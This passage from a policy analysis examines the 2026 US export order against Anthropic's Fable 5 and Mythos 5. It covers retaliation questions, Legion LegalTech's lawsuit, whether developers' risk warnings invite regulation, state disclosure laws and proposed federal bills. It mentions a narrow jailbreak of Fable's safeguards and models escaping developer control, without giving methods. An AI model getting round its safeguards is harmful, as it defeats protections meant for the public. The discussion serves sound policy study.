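Neither case decides anything about the June order, which came from a different department under a different statute. But Lin's ruling makes the suspicion harder to dismiss, because she found that the President and a member of his cabinet had punished Anthropic for its speech less than four months earlier. Hegseth also celebrated the June order in public, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon was right to throw the company out.

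The choice of target also looks suspicious. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If Anthropic's comparison tests are right, several other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, but their makers received no such letter.

There is also good evidence that the order was not retaliation. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Officials say they asked for a fix before imposing anything. Commerce eased the order after two weeks and lifted it in less than three, whereas the Pentagon was still defending its measures in August. The administration also asked Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, to limit a release. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved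 partners. OpenAI was responding to a request, though, while Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties.

Anthropic has not publicly accused Commerce of retaliation. It called the order a misunderstanding on the first day and later thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Anthropic needs the government's permission to sell its main product and so has reason to be polite, which makes its public position weak evidence of what its executives believe.

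A retaliation claim would depend on the government's motive. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic first had to show that its speech had prompted the government's actions, and the government then had to rebut that. The Pentagon had very little evidence to offer, and had even conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Commerce could point to the Amazon report, which predated the order and came from outside the government. Retaliation therefore remains possible, but it would be considerably harder to prove than it was against the Pentagon. Internal messages could make it easier, for example by showing that officials ignored similar jailbreaks of other companies' models.

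### What Anthropic accepted

The government lifted the order on conditions. DW lists three, citing a letter that Reuters had seen. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) adds that Commerce had also reassessed the risk of diversion. Anthropic published its own list of commitments the same day. Some seem to match the conditions in the letter, but the pairing below is an inference.

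| Condition in Lutnick's letter | What Anthropic promised in public |
|---|---|
| Find and address security risks proactively | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and let it test the new safeguards |
| Work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with staff to help test them |
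| Report malicious activity to the government | Share threat reports before publishing them and join a government clearinghouse for software flaws |
| No matching condition reported | Provide staff and computing power for joint research |
| No matching condition reported | Work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry |

In the letter's final paragraph, which the law firm Spencer Fane quotes, Commerce reserves the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails "to adhere to its commitments". The specific terms of those commitments remain undisclosed, according to the firm, so outsiders can't tell what would count as a failure.

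Anthropic had tested models with the government for nearly two years, so parts of this were not new. But one condition gave Commerce a say in how Anthropic launches future models, which goes well beyond the original complaint about one way around one model's safeguards. The government got that condition by threatening to reimpose an order whose legality was in doubt.

### Legion's lawsuit

The only known direct challenge to the June order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, which sued the United States in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and built its platform on Anthropic's models. It is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have cut off those developers even if Anthropic had been able to check nationalities. Legion called the harm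 to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argues that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general rules for how agencies make decisions. Lutnick's letter did not rely on IEEPA, but the protection for informational materials comes from that act. Anthropic is not a party to the case.

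Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act is an obstacle to the third claim because it exempts most of Commerce's actions under that statute from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its judicial review provisions. Legion could still argue that Commerce exceeded the authority Congress gave it or violated the Constitution, but courts apply a demanding standard to such claims.

By early December 2026, no ruling, settlement or dismissal in *Legion Legaltech v. United States* had become public. The models became available again eight days after Legion sued, so the government can easily argue that the case is moot, since a judge can't usefully cancel an order that is no longer in force. Legion could answer that Commerce has expressly kept the option of reimposing the requirement. Courts sometimes let a case continue when the government has voluntarily stopped the disputed conduct but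 remains free to resume it.

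## Should a developer's own risk warnings shape regulation?

In April 2026, Anthropic said publicly that it had built a model too good at hacking for general use. In June, the government barred foreigners from using that model's successors, and several people in the industry concluded that Anthropic had brought the order on itself. If they are right, other developers have a reason to say less about what their models can do. It is also unclear how far officials should trust such warnings, since they come from the company selling the product.

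### Did the warnings bring on the order?

The Financial Times measured how often Anthropic and OpenAI talk about danger, in an analysis carried by Ars Technica as *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). The newspaper counted words such as "harmful", "dangerous" and "misaligned" in official statements, social media posts and articles by each company or its chief executive. About 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI. Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times and OpenAI used it 30 times.

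The difference is large, but counting words is a rough way to measure warnings. The newspaper's examples include "vulnerability", which a company running a programme to find vulnerabilities can hardly avoid, and "safeguard", which often appears in reassurances. Anthropic's use of risk-related words had also fallen by about half since the same period of 2023, when no government was restricting its models.

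Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the ban showed Amodei's "ridiculous fear-mongering" had finally paid off, adding, "One reaps what one sows." He still disapproved of the ban, and TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he compared it to banning the printing press. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also criticised both sides, writing that Anthropic had added to public anxiety about Mythos but that regulators should cut through hype rather than feed it.

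The timing counts against LeCun's explanation. Anthropic had been warning about Mythos since April, and a source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government several times of the launch planned for 9 June. Officials did not object. The jailbreak report emerged that week. Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, and the letter arrived on Friday.

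One warning was new, however. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published on 10 June, described Mythos as proof that AI models are "tools of global and national strategic consequence" and asked for a government power to block dangerous ones. Officials may well have had the essay in mind that Friday. But it asked for new legislation, and its publication doesn't explain why they wanted Fable taken down within 90 minutes.

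The letter offers little evidence of whether Anthropic's warnings influenced the decision. The extracts Bloomberg published on 16 June, as reprinted in the News Times, don't mention the company's public statements. But Bloomberg also reported that the letter gave no basis for the restrictions, so the omission can't rule out any particular motive. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such evaluations to CAISI, the department's testing centre. If CAISI measured the danger itself, officials didn't need to rely on Anthropic's warnings, but they haven't published that evaluation.

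OpenAI's experience is better evidence, because saying little about risk did not protect it from a restriction. It had used risk-related words about an eighth as often as Anthropic, yet two weeks after the order the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had not described the model as exceptionally dangerous. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI placed it below its own Critical threshold because tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers produced the beginnings of an exploit but never a working one.

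The White House only made a request of OpenAI, a gentler response than Anthropic received. OpenAI's choice of words may have helped, but a better explanation is probably that it had been working with officials on the launch since before the action against Anthropic. By 8 July the administration had lifted the limits on GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though a White House official insisted that no company needed its permission to launch.

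The warnings also appear to have influenced officials. The phrase "Mythos-like" shows that they were using Anthropic's model as their yardstick. The day after the order, one official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set, even though GPT-5.5 had nearly tied with Mythos Preview in British tests. Anthropic's publicity probably helped create the impression that other models were less dangerous.

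David Sacks, the presidential adviser who publicly defended the order, explicitly linked it to Anthropic's own warnings. According to New Kerala's *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, and so couldn't call a jailbreak of the model's guardrails "not serious". He may have thought of this argument only after the decision, but it shows how useful the warnings were for defending the order.

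*The Munition in Every Press Release*, a speculative essay that sets out the case against Anthropic's messaging, concludes more modestly that the warnings more plausibly made the job easier for a regulator who already wanted to act. This fits the evidence better than LeCun's version does. *Fable's Iron Curtain* adds that Amodei's essay may have come just before the order because he had foreseen that governments would take an interest in such models. If so, the models' capabilities prompted both the warnings and the order, and some restriction might have come even if Anthropic had said nothing.

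### What a warning is worth

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else. Its staff can run the model for months without safeguards, see which attacks nearly worked and compare it with unreleased versions. Outside testers usually get less time and less access. The public may also be hearing less from the government's own testers. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes reports that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. A public report in July carried CAISI's name, but it was about a Chinese model.

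Warnings are also more believable when they hurt the company's own business. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and many users complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad. On the day of the order, Anthropic said its 30-day retention of customer data "carries real costs for us with customers". A company that expected no misuse would have little reason to annoy its customers.

But Anthropic also gained from some of these precautions. Mythos got far more press coverage than other models launched this year, according to data in the Financial Times analysis. Anthropic also filed confidentially to go public a few weeks before the order. *The Munition in Every Press Release* points out that investors will read the same warning that regulators take as a reason to restrict the model as a sign that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors.

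Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* similarly argues that Anthropic's data retention policy loses the company some goodwill now but could benefit it later if it decided to train on the stored data. Records of real use are among the most valuable material for improving a model. Anthropic says it doesn't train on the records it keeps, but it hasn't given them to an outside party that could guarantee this.

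Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Mythos announcement "incredible marketing" in April and compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them. That same month, he announced that OpenAI would limit a hacking model of its own to approved users (Business Today, *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access*, 2026). In September, OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating for hacking. The British tests have since shown that the abilities are real, which makes the charge that Anthropic invented the danger harder to support, although a true warning can also be good advertising.

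Stratechery thinks that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, and finds this more worrying than cynicism, because people who believe that only they can be trusted with a technology will tend to find a safety reason for whatever helps their business. Anthropic launched Fable with a hidden measure that gave worse help to people developing frontier language models. Its stated reason was that other developers might build equally risky models without equal safeguards. It expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and made it visible after protests. The safety reason and the commercial one led to the same policy, so an outsider can't tell which mattered more.

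Critics make the same complaint about the rules that Anthropic supports. "Regulatory capture" means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, for example by backing rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Eight months later he cited Anthropic's warnings as a reason to take the jailbreak seriously. If the warnings were only scare tactics, they would not be evidence that the model was dangerous. Sacks could answer that he was only holding Anthropic to its word, but that would show that the company had contradicted itself, not how dangerous Fable was.

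Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that AI companies use warnings to avoid regulation. He says that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives talk about the end of civilisation, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. He notes that American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks, but that by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was talking about extinction-level danger.

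Executives' vocabulary did change, but that doesn't show why they talked as they did, and AI models had improved a great deal in between. The argument is also weaker for hacking than for extinction. The OpenBSD flaw Anthropic announced in April was in software people were using, and OpenBSD's developers had to patch it.

A developer also chooses what to leave out. Anthropic publicized the OpenBSD flaw, while curl's maintainer reported the much less impressive result on that program. Anthropic's first statement on the jailbreak left out the exploit code. Officials can therefore treat a developer's warning as good evidence that some danger exists, but as weaker evidence of how large it is and no evidence about dangers the developer hasn't mentioned.

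### Dangerous without safeguards, or dangerous as sold?

*The Munition in Every Press Release* suggests that a regulator could cite Project Glasswing as proof that Anthropic already believed its technology needed controlling. This is partly right. By limiting Mythos to chosen partners, Anthropic conceded that the model's full abilities could do serious harm and that having fewer users reduced the risk, so it could hardly claim that there was nothing to regulate.

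But the company didn't concede that the Commerce Department had the power to act, or that excluding every foreigner was a sensible way to reduce the risk. The department's power has to come from a statute, whatever the company thinks of its own product.

In American courts, a customer who falls on a shop's stairs generally can't use the shop's later repairs to prove it was negligent, partly because owners might otherwise put off repairs. The rule is limited to measures taken after an accident, so it wouldn't cover Glasswing, but the same reasoning applies. If officials use a voluntary restriction as evidence against the developer that imposed it, other developers have a reason to release their models without restrictions.

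Much of the argument about Anthropic's consistency comes from confusing two claims. Anthropic's warning in April was about the serious harm someone could do with a model's full abilities, without safeguards. In June it said that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market, which is a claim about the harm ordinary customers could do with the product they get.

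Sacks in effect argued that the jailbreak had removed the difference. A universal jailbreak would do that, but with a narrow one, officials still have to determine what the customer gained, and Anthropic's later tests suggest that the Amazon researchers gained nothing. Officials could use the warnings about Mythos to judge how bad a complete failure of the safeguards might be, but not how close Fable was to one.

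Officials need to know how dangerous a model is both with and without its safeguards, but for different decisions. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the classifiers, so rules on protecting weights should depend on how dangerous the model is without safeguards. A decision about a public launch should depend mostly on the model as sold, with some allowance for the chance that the safeguards fail. OpenAI drew the same distinction when it launched Astra in September.

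### What officials learn from a warning, and from silence

An example with invented numbers shows how much a warning should change an official's mind. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, so that before hearing anything the official puts the chance at 20%. Developers warn about 90% of the dangerous models and, through excessive caution, about 10% of the safe ones. The official then hears 180 correct warnings and 80 mistaken ones. The chance that a model with a warning is dangerous is

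180 / (180 + 80) = 69%.

Now suppose warnings are good for sales, and developers issue them for 60% of safe models. The official still hears the 180 correct warnings, but also 480 mistaken ones, and the chance that a model with a warning is dangerous falls to 27%. A warning is informative only if safe models seldom get one, so marketing does damage even if every dangerous model still comes with a warning.

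Fear of a ban also does damage by discouraging warnings. Suppose developers see what happened to Anthropic and warn about only 30% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones.

| How developers behave | Dangerous models with a warning | Safe models with a warning | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly candid | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69% | 3% |
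| Warning to impress buyers | 180 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 27% | 6% |
| Afraid of a ban | 60 of 200 | 16 of 800 | 79% | 15% |

When developers are candid, officials have little reason to worry about a model that comes without a warning, because only 3% of such models are dangerous. When developers are afraid, that share rises to 15%, and the number of dangerous models without a warning rises from 20 to 140. Developers issue few warnings in this case, but 79% of them are justified, a higher share than before, so an official who checks only whether past warnings were justified would think the system had improved.

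Nobody knows the real rates, but so far there is little sign that developers have gone quiet. In the summer, *The Munition in Every Press Release* proposed watching whether Anthropic's competitors toned down their language. OpenAI instead publicly rated Astra Critical and still launched it two days later, which ought to reassure other developers that a frank rating doesn't automatically lead to a ban. But OpenAI's own framework had committed it to rating the model, so silence would have been awkward. The public also wouldn't see any warnings that a company's lawyers removed from a draft.

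### State laws that use developers' own promises

Three states already base their rules on developers' own statements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how the company tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 have similar requirements.

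Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, describe developers' duties under New York law. A developer must review its framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each model by the time the model launches, and send the state confidential summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months. It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (California allows 15 days), or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York forbids materially false or misleading statements in these reports to the state.

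Under this approach, legislators don't have to predict which abilities will be dangerous. The developer sets its own standard, and the state can punish it for failing to meet that standard. But a careful company that publishes exact thresholds takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. New York's rule on changes helps a little, because a developer that weakens its promises has to explain why in public.

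A framework can also be wrong, and Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic has repeatedly seen this in its own voluntary policies. A fixed list of requirements can direct nearly all of a company's compliance work to things that hardly matter, while leaving out serious risks that turn up later. A company can fix a voluntary policy more easily than a legislature can fix a law.

Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, expect people to use the new records against the companies that write them. Their main example is Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested in public that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to give regulators a full account. When investors sued, the court compared the two versions and let key claims go ahead. The court also let investors test the phrase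 "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition, but not the vaguer "fully driverless".

The risk of being sued discourages an AI developer from telling customers that its model is uniquely powerful while telling the state that it is routine, because a plaintiff can compare the two statements. But the same risk also encourages vagueness. Pao and colleagues advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public, since a court is less likely to measure it against a legal definition. That is sensible advice for a company, but a regulator learns much less from "powerful" than from "can build a working exploit for a hardened browser".

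The same could happen inside companies. A new Connecticut law requires large developers to give their directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports of catastrophic risk. If a disaster followed and the share price fell, investors could use those summaries to argue that the company had known its public statements were false. Directors will be better informed, but the risk of such lawsuits may lead managers to try to keep alarming words out of the summaries.

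Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can catch a company that publishes a framework and ignores it, which a reader of the framework can't do. Whether audits also correct exaggerated or missing warnings depends on what auditors may examine. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its promises will pass one that keeps very weak promises. To find a missing warning, the auditor has to test the model or at least question the developer's conclusions.

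A yearly audit is also slow for this technology. Within five months of launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI had a successor that could take over the hardened British test network, where every attempt by GPT-5.6 had failed. An auditor who visited in June would have missed the change.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the three state laws a good first step. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she argues that audits also need legal liability behind them, so that companies bear the burden of showing they aren't taking unreasonable risks.

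### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Amodei supported disclosure laws for years but now thinks they are not enough. In his essay of 10 June, he compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies planes before they carry passengers. An independent body, either a government agency or a government-authorised private one, would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. It would look for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, subject to protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

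Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published at the same time, gives the details. The developer would publish its own risk assessment at least every six months. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would read the unredacted version, get access to the company's most capable models, and publish a review that includes any disagreements with the assessment. Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so the framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. The framework would also ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements.

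Two days after the essay, the government blocked two of Anthropic's models. In *Did Anthropic Ask for This?*, SE Gyges (2026) goes through Amodei's proposal phrase by phrase and concludes that Anthropic got exactly what it had asked for. In this reading, Amazon provided the third-party assessment, hacking was one of the listed risks, and the courts were the protection against arbitrary decisions. Gyges argues that Anthropic had had years to ask for any other protection it wanted.

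It had in fact said so in the framework. The comparison below uses the safeguards listed there, although Anthropic presents several as options for legislators rather than firm demands.

| | Anthropic's framework | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer | Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and an unpublished government evaluation |
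| What justifies a block | Significant catastrophic risk from the model as deployed, with its safeguards counted | A risk that foreign military intelligence would get the model |
| Treatment of rivals | The same standard for models of equal ability | A request to OpenAI, and no reported letter to anyone else |
| How the developer can object | Fast court review, or the agency has to sue first | A licence application that officials presume they will deny, or a lawsuit |

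Gyges is therefore wrong that the order matched the proposal word for word. But his objection that Anthropic kept asking for stronger government powers whoever was in office is harder to answer. A statute can require consistent treatment, but it only works if officials obey it, and a federal judge found in August that this administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic over a different dispute. The framework addresses this by making the agency go to court before it can act, or at least by letting a developer challenge it quickly.

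Gyges also suspects that Anthropic imagined these rules applying mostly to others, such as academics, small companies and open-source projects. The proposed thresholds make that unlikely for now. The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Few if any university groups would qualify. But Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on abilities may make sense later, and that could bring in smaller developers.

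Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted on the day the essay came out that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The thresholds partly weaken that charge, since they would burden Anthropic and its largest rivals alike. But a company can still shape a standard by helping to write it. After the order, Anthropic began working with the government, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Fortune (2026) remarked on the absence of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, from the first group, although Anthropic said that others were welcome.

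Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry", just as players in a sport should not be the referees. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic decide which models pass, but a weaker reason to ignore its draft, since legislators can compare it with others and rewrite it.

Amodei rejects the idea that the industry needs better marketing. He writes that people worry about AI because its risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. He may well be sincere, but officials can't base a rule on one executive's sense of duty, because the next executive may not share it.

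### A warning as a reason to test

If a warning is good evidence that a model needs checking but poor evidence of whether it is dangerous, the natural response is to test the model. Suppose officials have a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and that its error rates are the same whether or not the developer gave a warning. In the case where developers warn to impress buyers, 660 of 1,000 models come with a warning. Banning all 660 would stop 180 dangerous models and 480 safe ones. Testing them and banning only those flagged would stop 162 dangerous models and 48 safe ones.

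However, 18 dangerous models pass the test and reach the public. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe, officials might reasonably limit access while a longer test runs. That is much less drastic than an indefinite ban, and the developer would know how to get the restriction lifted.

Testing only the models that come with warnings would still reward developers for staying silent. If fear leads developers to warn about only 60 of the 200 dangerous models, the test catches 54 of those 60, and the other 140 go untested. Testing every model catches 180 dangerous models, whatever developers say, but it takes 1,000 tests rather than 76 and wrongly flags 80 safe models.

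Under Amodei's proposal, training computation determines which models get tested, so a developer can't avoid the test by keeping quiet about risks and has little to gain from either silence or exaggeration. Evaluators can still use the developer's warnings to decide where to look first. For example, an evaluator who hears that a model is unusually good at escaping a browser's sandbox can spend more time on browsers.

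Toner suggests assessing each company's most capable models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, rather than before each launch. Companies are in a hurry to launch, so any check required beforehand will be under pressure to finish quickly, and a model can also leak or do harm inside the company before launch. With regular assessments, a developer would report dangers to an evaluator who already knew the model, rather than announcing them in the same week as a product. Quarterly assessments could still miss a model trained and launched between them, so some check on unusually large jumps in ability would have to remain.

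The June executive order on AI lets developers voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before launch. But according to S&P Global, Kessler also told the House committee that BIS can restrict a company's models if the company doesn't take part. A developer that submits a model early and describes its dangers frankly can't know whether it will get advice or another letter. Developers are more likely to be frank if they know in advance which test results would lead to a restriction and how to get it lifted.

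## What rules could replace case-by-case orders?

After the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, members of Congress had to ask the department what Anthropic could do to get the restriction lifted. A published rule would set out those steps in advance and apply to Anthropic's rivals too. The main candidates are the voluntary system the White House set up in June, an export control with published thresholds, a new statute, and a shared technical scale for judging jailbreaks.

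### The voluntary system

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5. Under the order, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), developers are expected to ask the government whether a model they are building counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, decides by measuring the model's hacking abilities against a classified benchmark.

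If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft of the order, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The order doesn't define a trusted partner or say how long the partners' early access lasts or when everyone else gets the model, although some press reports described the 30 days as a review before public launch. Just Security points out that the government and a developer could restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

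The government calls all this voluntary. Nothing in the order, by its own terms, authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It could hardly have authorised one, since it invokes no statute, and a president can't create a licensing system for an industry without one.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 later that month shows how voluntary the system was in practice. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials which ones were taking part. Sam Altman announced the change to users as "bad news". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI complied with the request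 but objected to making such vetting the normal practice, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that although no single step amounts to licensing, the steps together do, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also calls the result licensing in practice. But a White House official said in July that no company needs White House permission to launch.

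The disagreement depends on what would happen to a company that refused. As Kessler told Congress, BIS can restrict that company's models. A request from officials with that power is not really voluntary, so the Center for American Progress has the better case. But its evidence is mostly two episodes in one month. Anthropic and OpenAI have both launched stronger models to the public since then, and nobody has reported an order against any of them.

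The system is less transparent than licensing, where applicants can normally read the requirements. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said on 26 June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", as PYMNTS reports, and blamed officials for not hiring the experts they needed.

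The administration finished the details of its AI testing framework in August but did not publish them. It was still refusing to release them in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials may know their own requirements by now, but outsiders can't check whether officials apply them evenly. Even at the companies, most staff have no security clearance, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, so they can't read classified rules about their own work.

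Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers' models might learn the answers in training, and foreign agencies would learn what the NSA considers dangerous. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish the kinds of task they include, the score that makes a model "covered" and what happens to a covered model.

The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism. Under secret rules, officials could make one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. This is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that anything like it has happened. A more immediate concern is that the order has Treasury and other agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. The law firm A&O Shearman was soon advising companies to position themselves for trusted-partner status. Such a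 system may suit large developers with good connections in Washington.

The White House has since extended its role. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Companies will find that deadline hard to ignore, whatever its legal status.

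### A published export control

The law firm Mayer Brown suggested in June that BIS could use its 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items that the control list doesn't yet cover. BIS can place an item there if it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons. Exporters then need a licence for every country except Canada. The listing lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. In 2020 BIS used the category for a kind of software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images.

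An entry for cyber-capable models would apply to every developer whose model fit the description. A developer could compare its model with the entry before launch and ask BIS for a ruling if unsure. The one-year limit would also make officials reconsider the control regularly, which is useful when rivals catch up within months.

The difficult part is describing which models the rule covers. BIS could use training computation, as its 2025 rule on weights did. Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to hacking skill, and a developer can add some of that skill later through specialised training. A test would measure the danger more directly. BIS could, for example, control any model that takes over a standard simulated network in more than half of its attempts.

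But test results become outdated quickly. No model finished The Last Ones, a British cyber range, until April, but several public models could by July. A rule set in April to control any model that could finish it would soon have covered models that any customer could buy.

BIS would also have to say whether a foreign customer who only sends prompts needs a licence, which is the clarification companies need most. Requiring one would contradict the advice BIS gave cloud companies between 2009 and 2014, and someone would probably sue. If BIS didn't require one, the control would protect weights from foreign laboratories but not restrict foreigners who use the model on an American server. Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

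No export control would stop misuse by Americans. Export law covers what leaves the country and what reaches a foreign person, so an American extortionist in Ohio who prompts a model in Virginia exports nothing. The June order cut off American criminals only because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. With a reliable nationality check, the extortionist would have kept access while foreign users, such as a German bank, lost it. Export law therefore can't require a developer to put safeguards on a model offered only to Americans.

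### A statute

Members of Congress have made three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December, when none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, sets out in detail how an emergency order would work, though she has since revised it. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For hacking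 to count, the model must provide help with a cyber weapon that isn't otherwise publicly available, or carry out an attack itself without meaningful human oversight. A model escaping its developer's control also counts.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it.

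A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The real order to Anthropic lasted 18 days, and defying an order of that length under these rules could cost $180 million for a single violation.

Under the July text, this procedure is also the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still be able to send another letter like the one in June. That letter relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models, and Commerce could argue that this is a different ground. A bill meant to replace such letters would need an explicit provision on what happens to the export powers.

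Under the July text, evidence would come mostly from independent verification organisations, which are private firms licensed by the regulator. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) adds that verifiers would report at least every six months and send each report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first.

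The bill also has a provision that suits restricted access. A developer normally has to publish a report on a model by the time it launches. If the developer launches the model confidentially for security reasons, it can give the report to the regulator and delay publication until the model goes to other users. A programme like Project Glasswing might qualify if its partners had to keep the model confidential.

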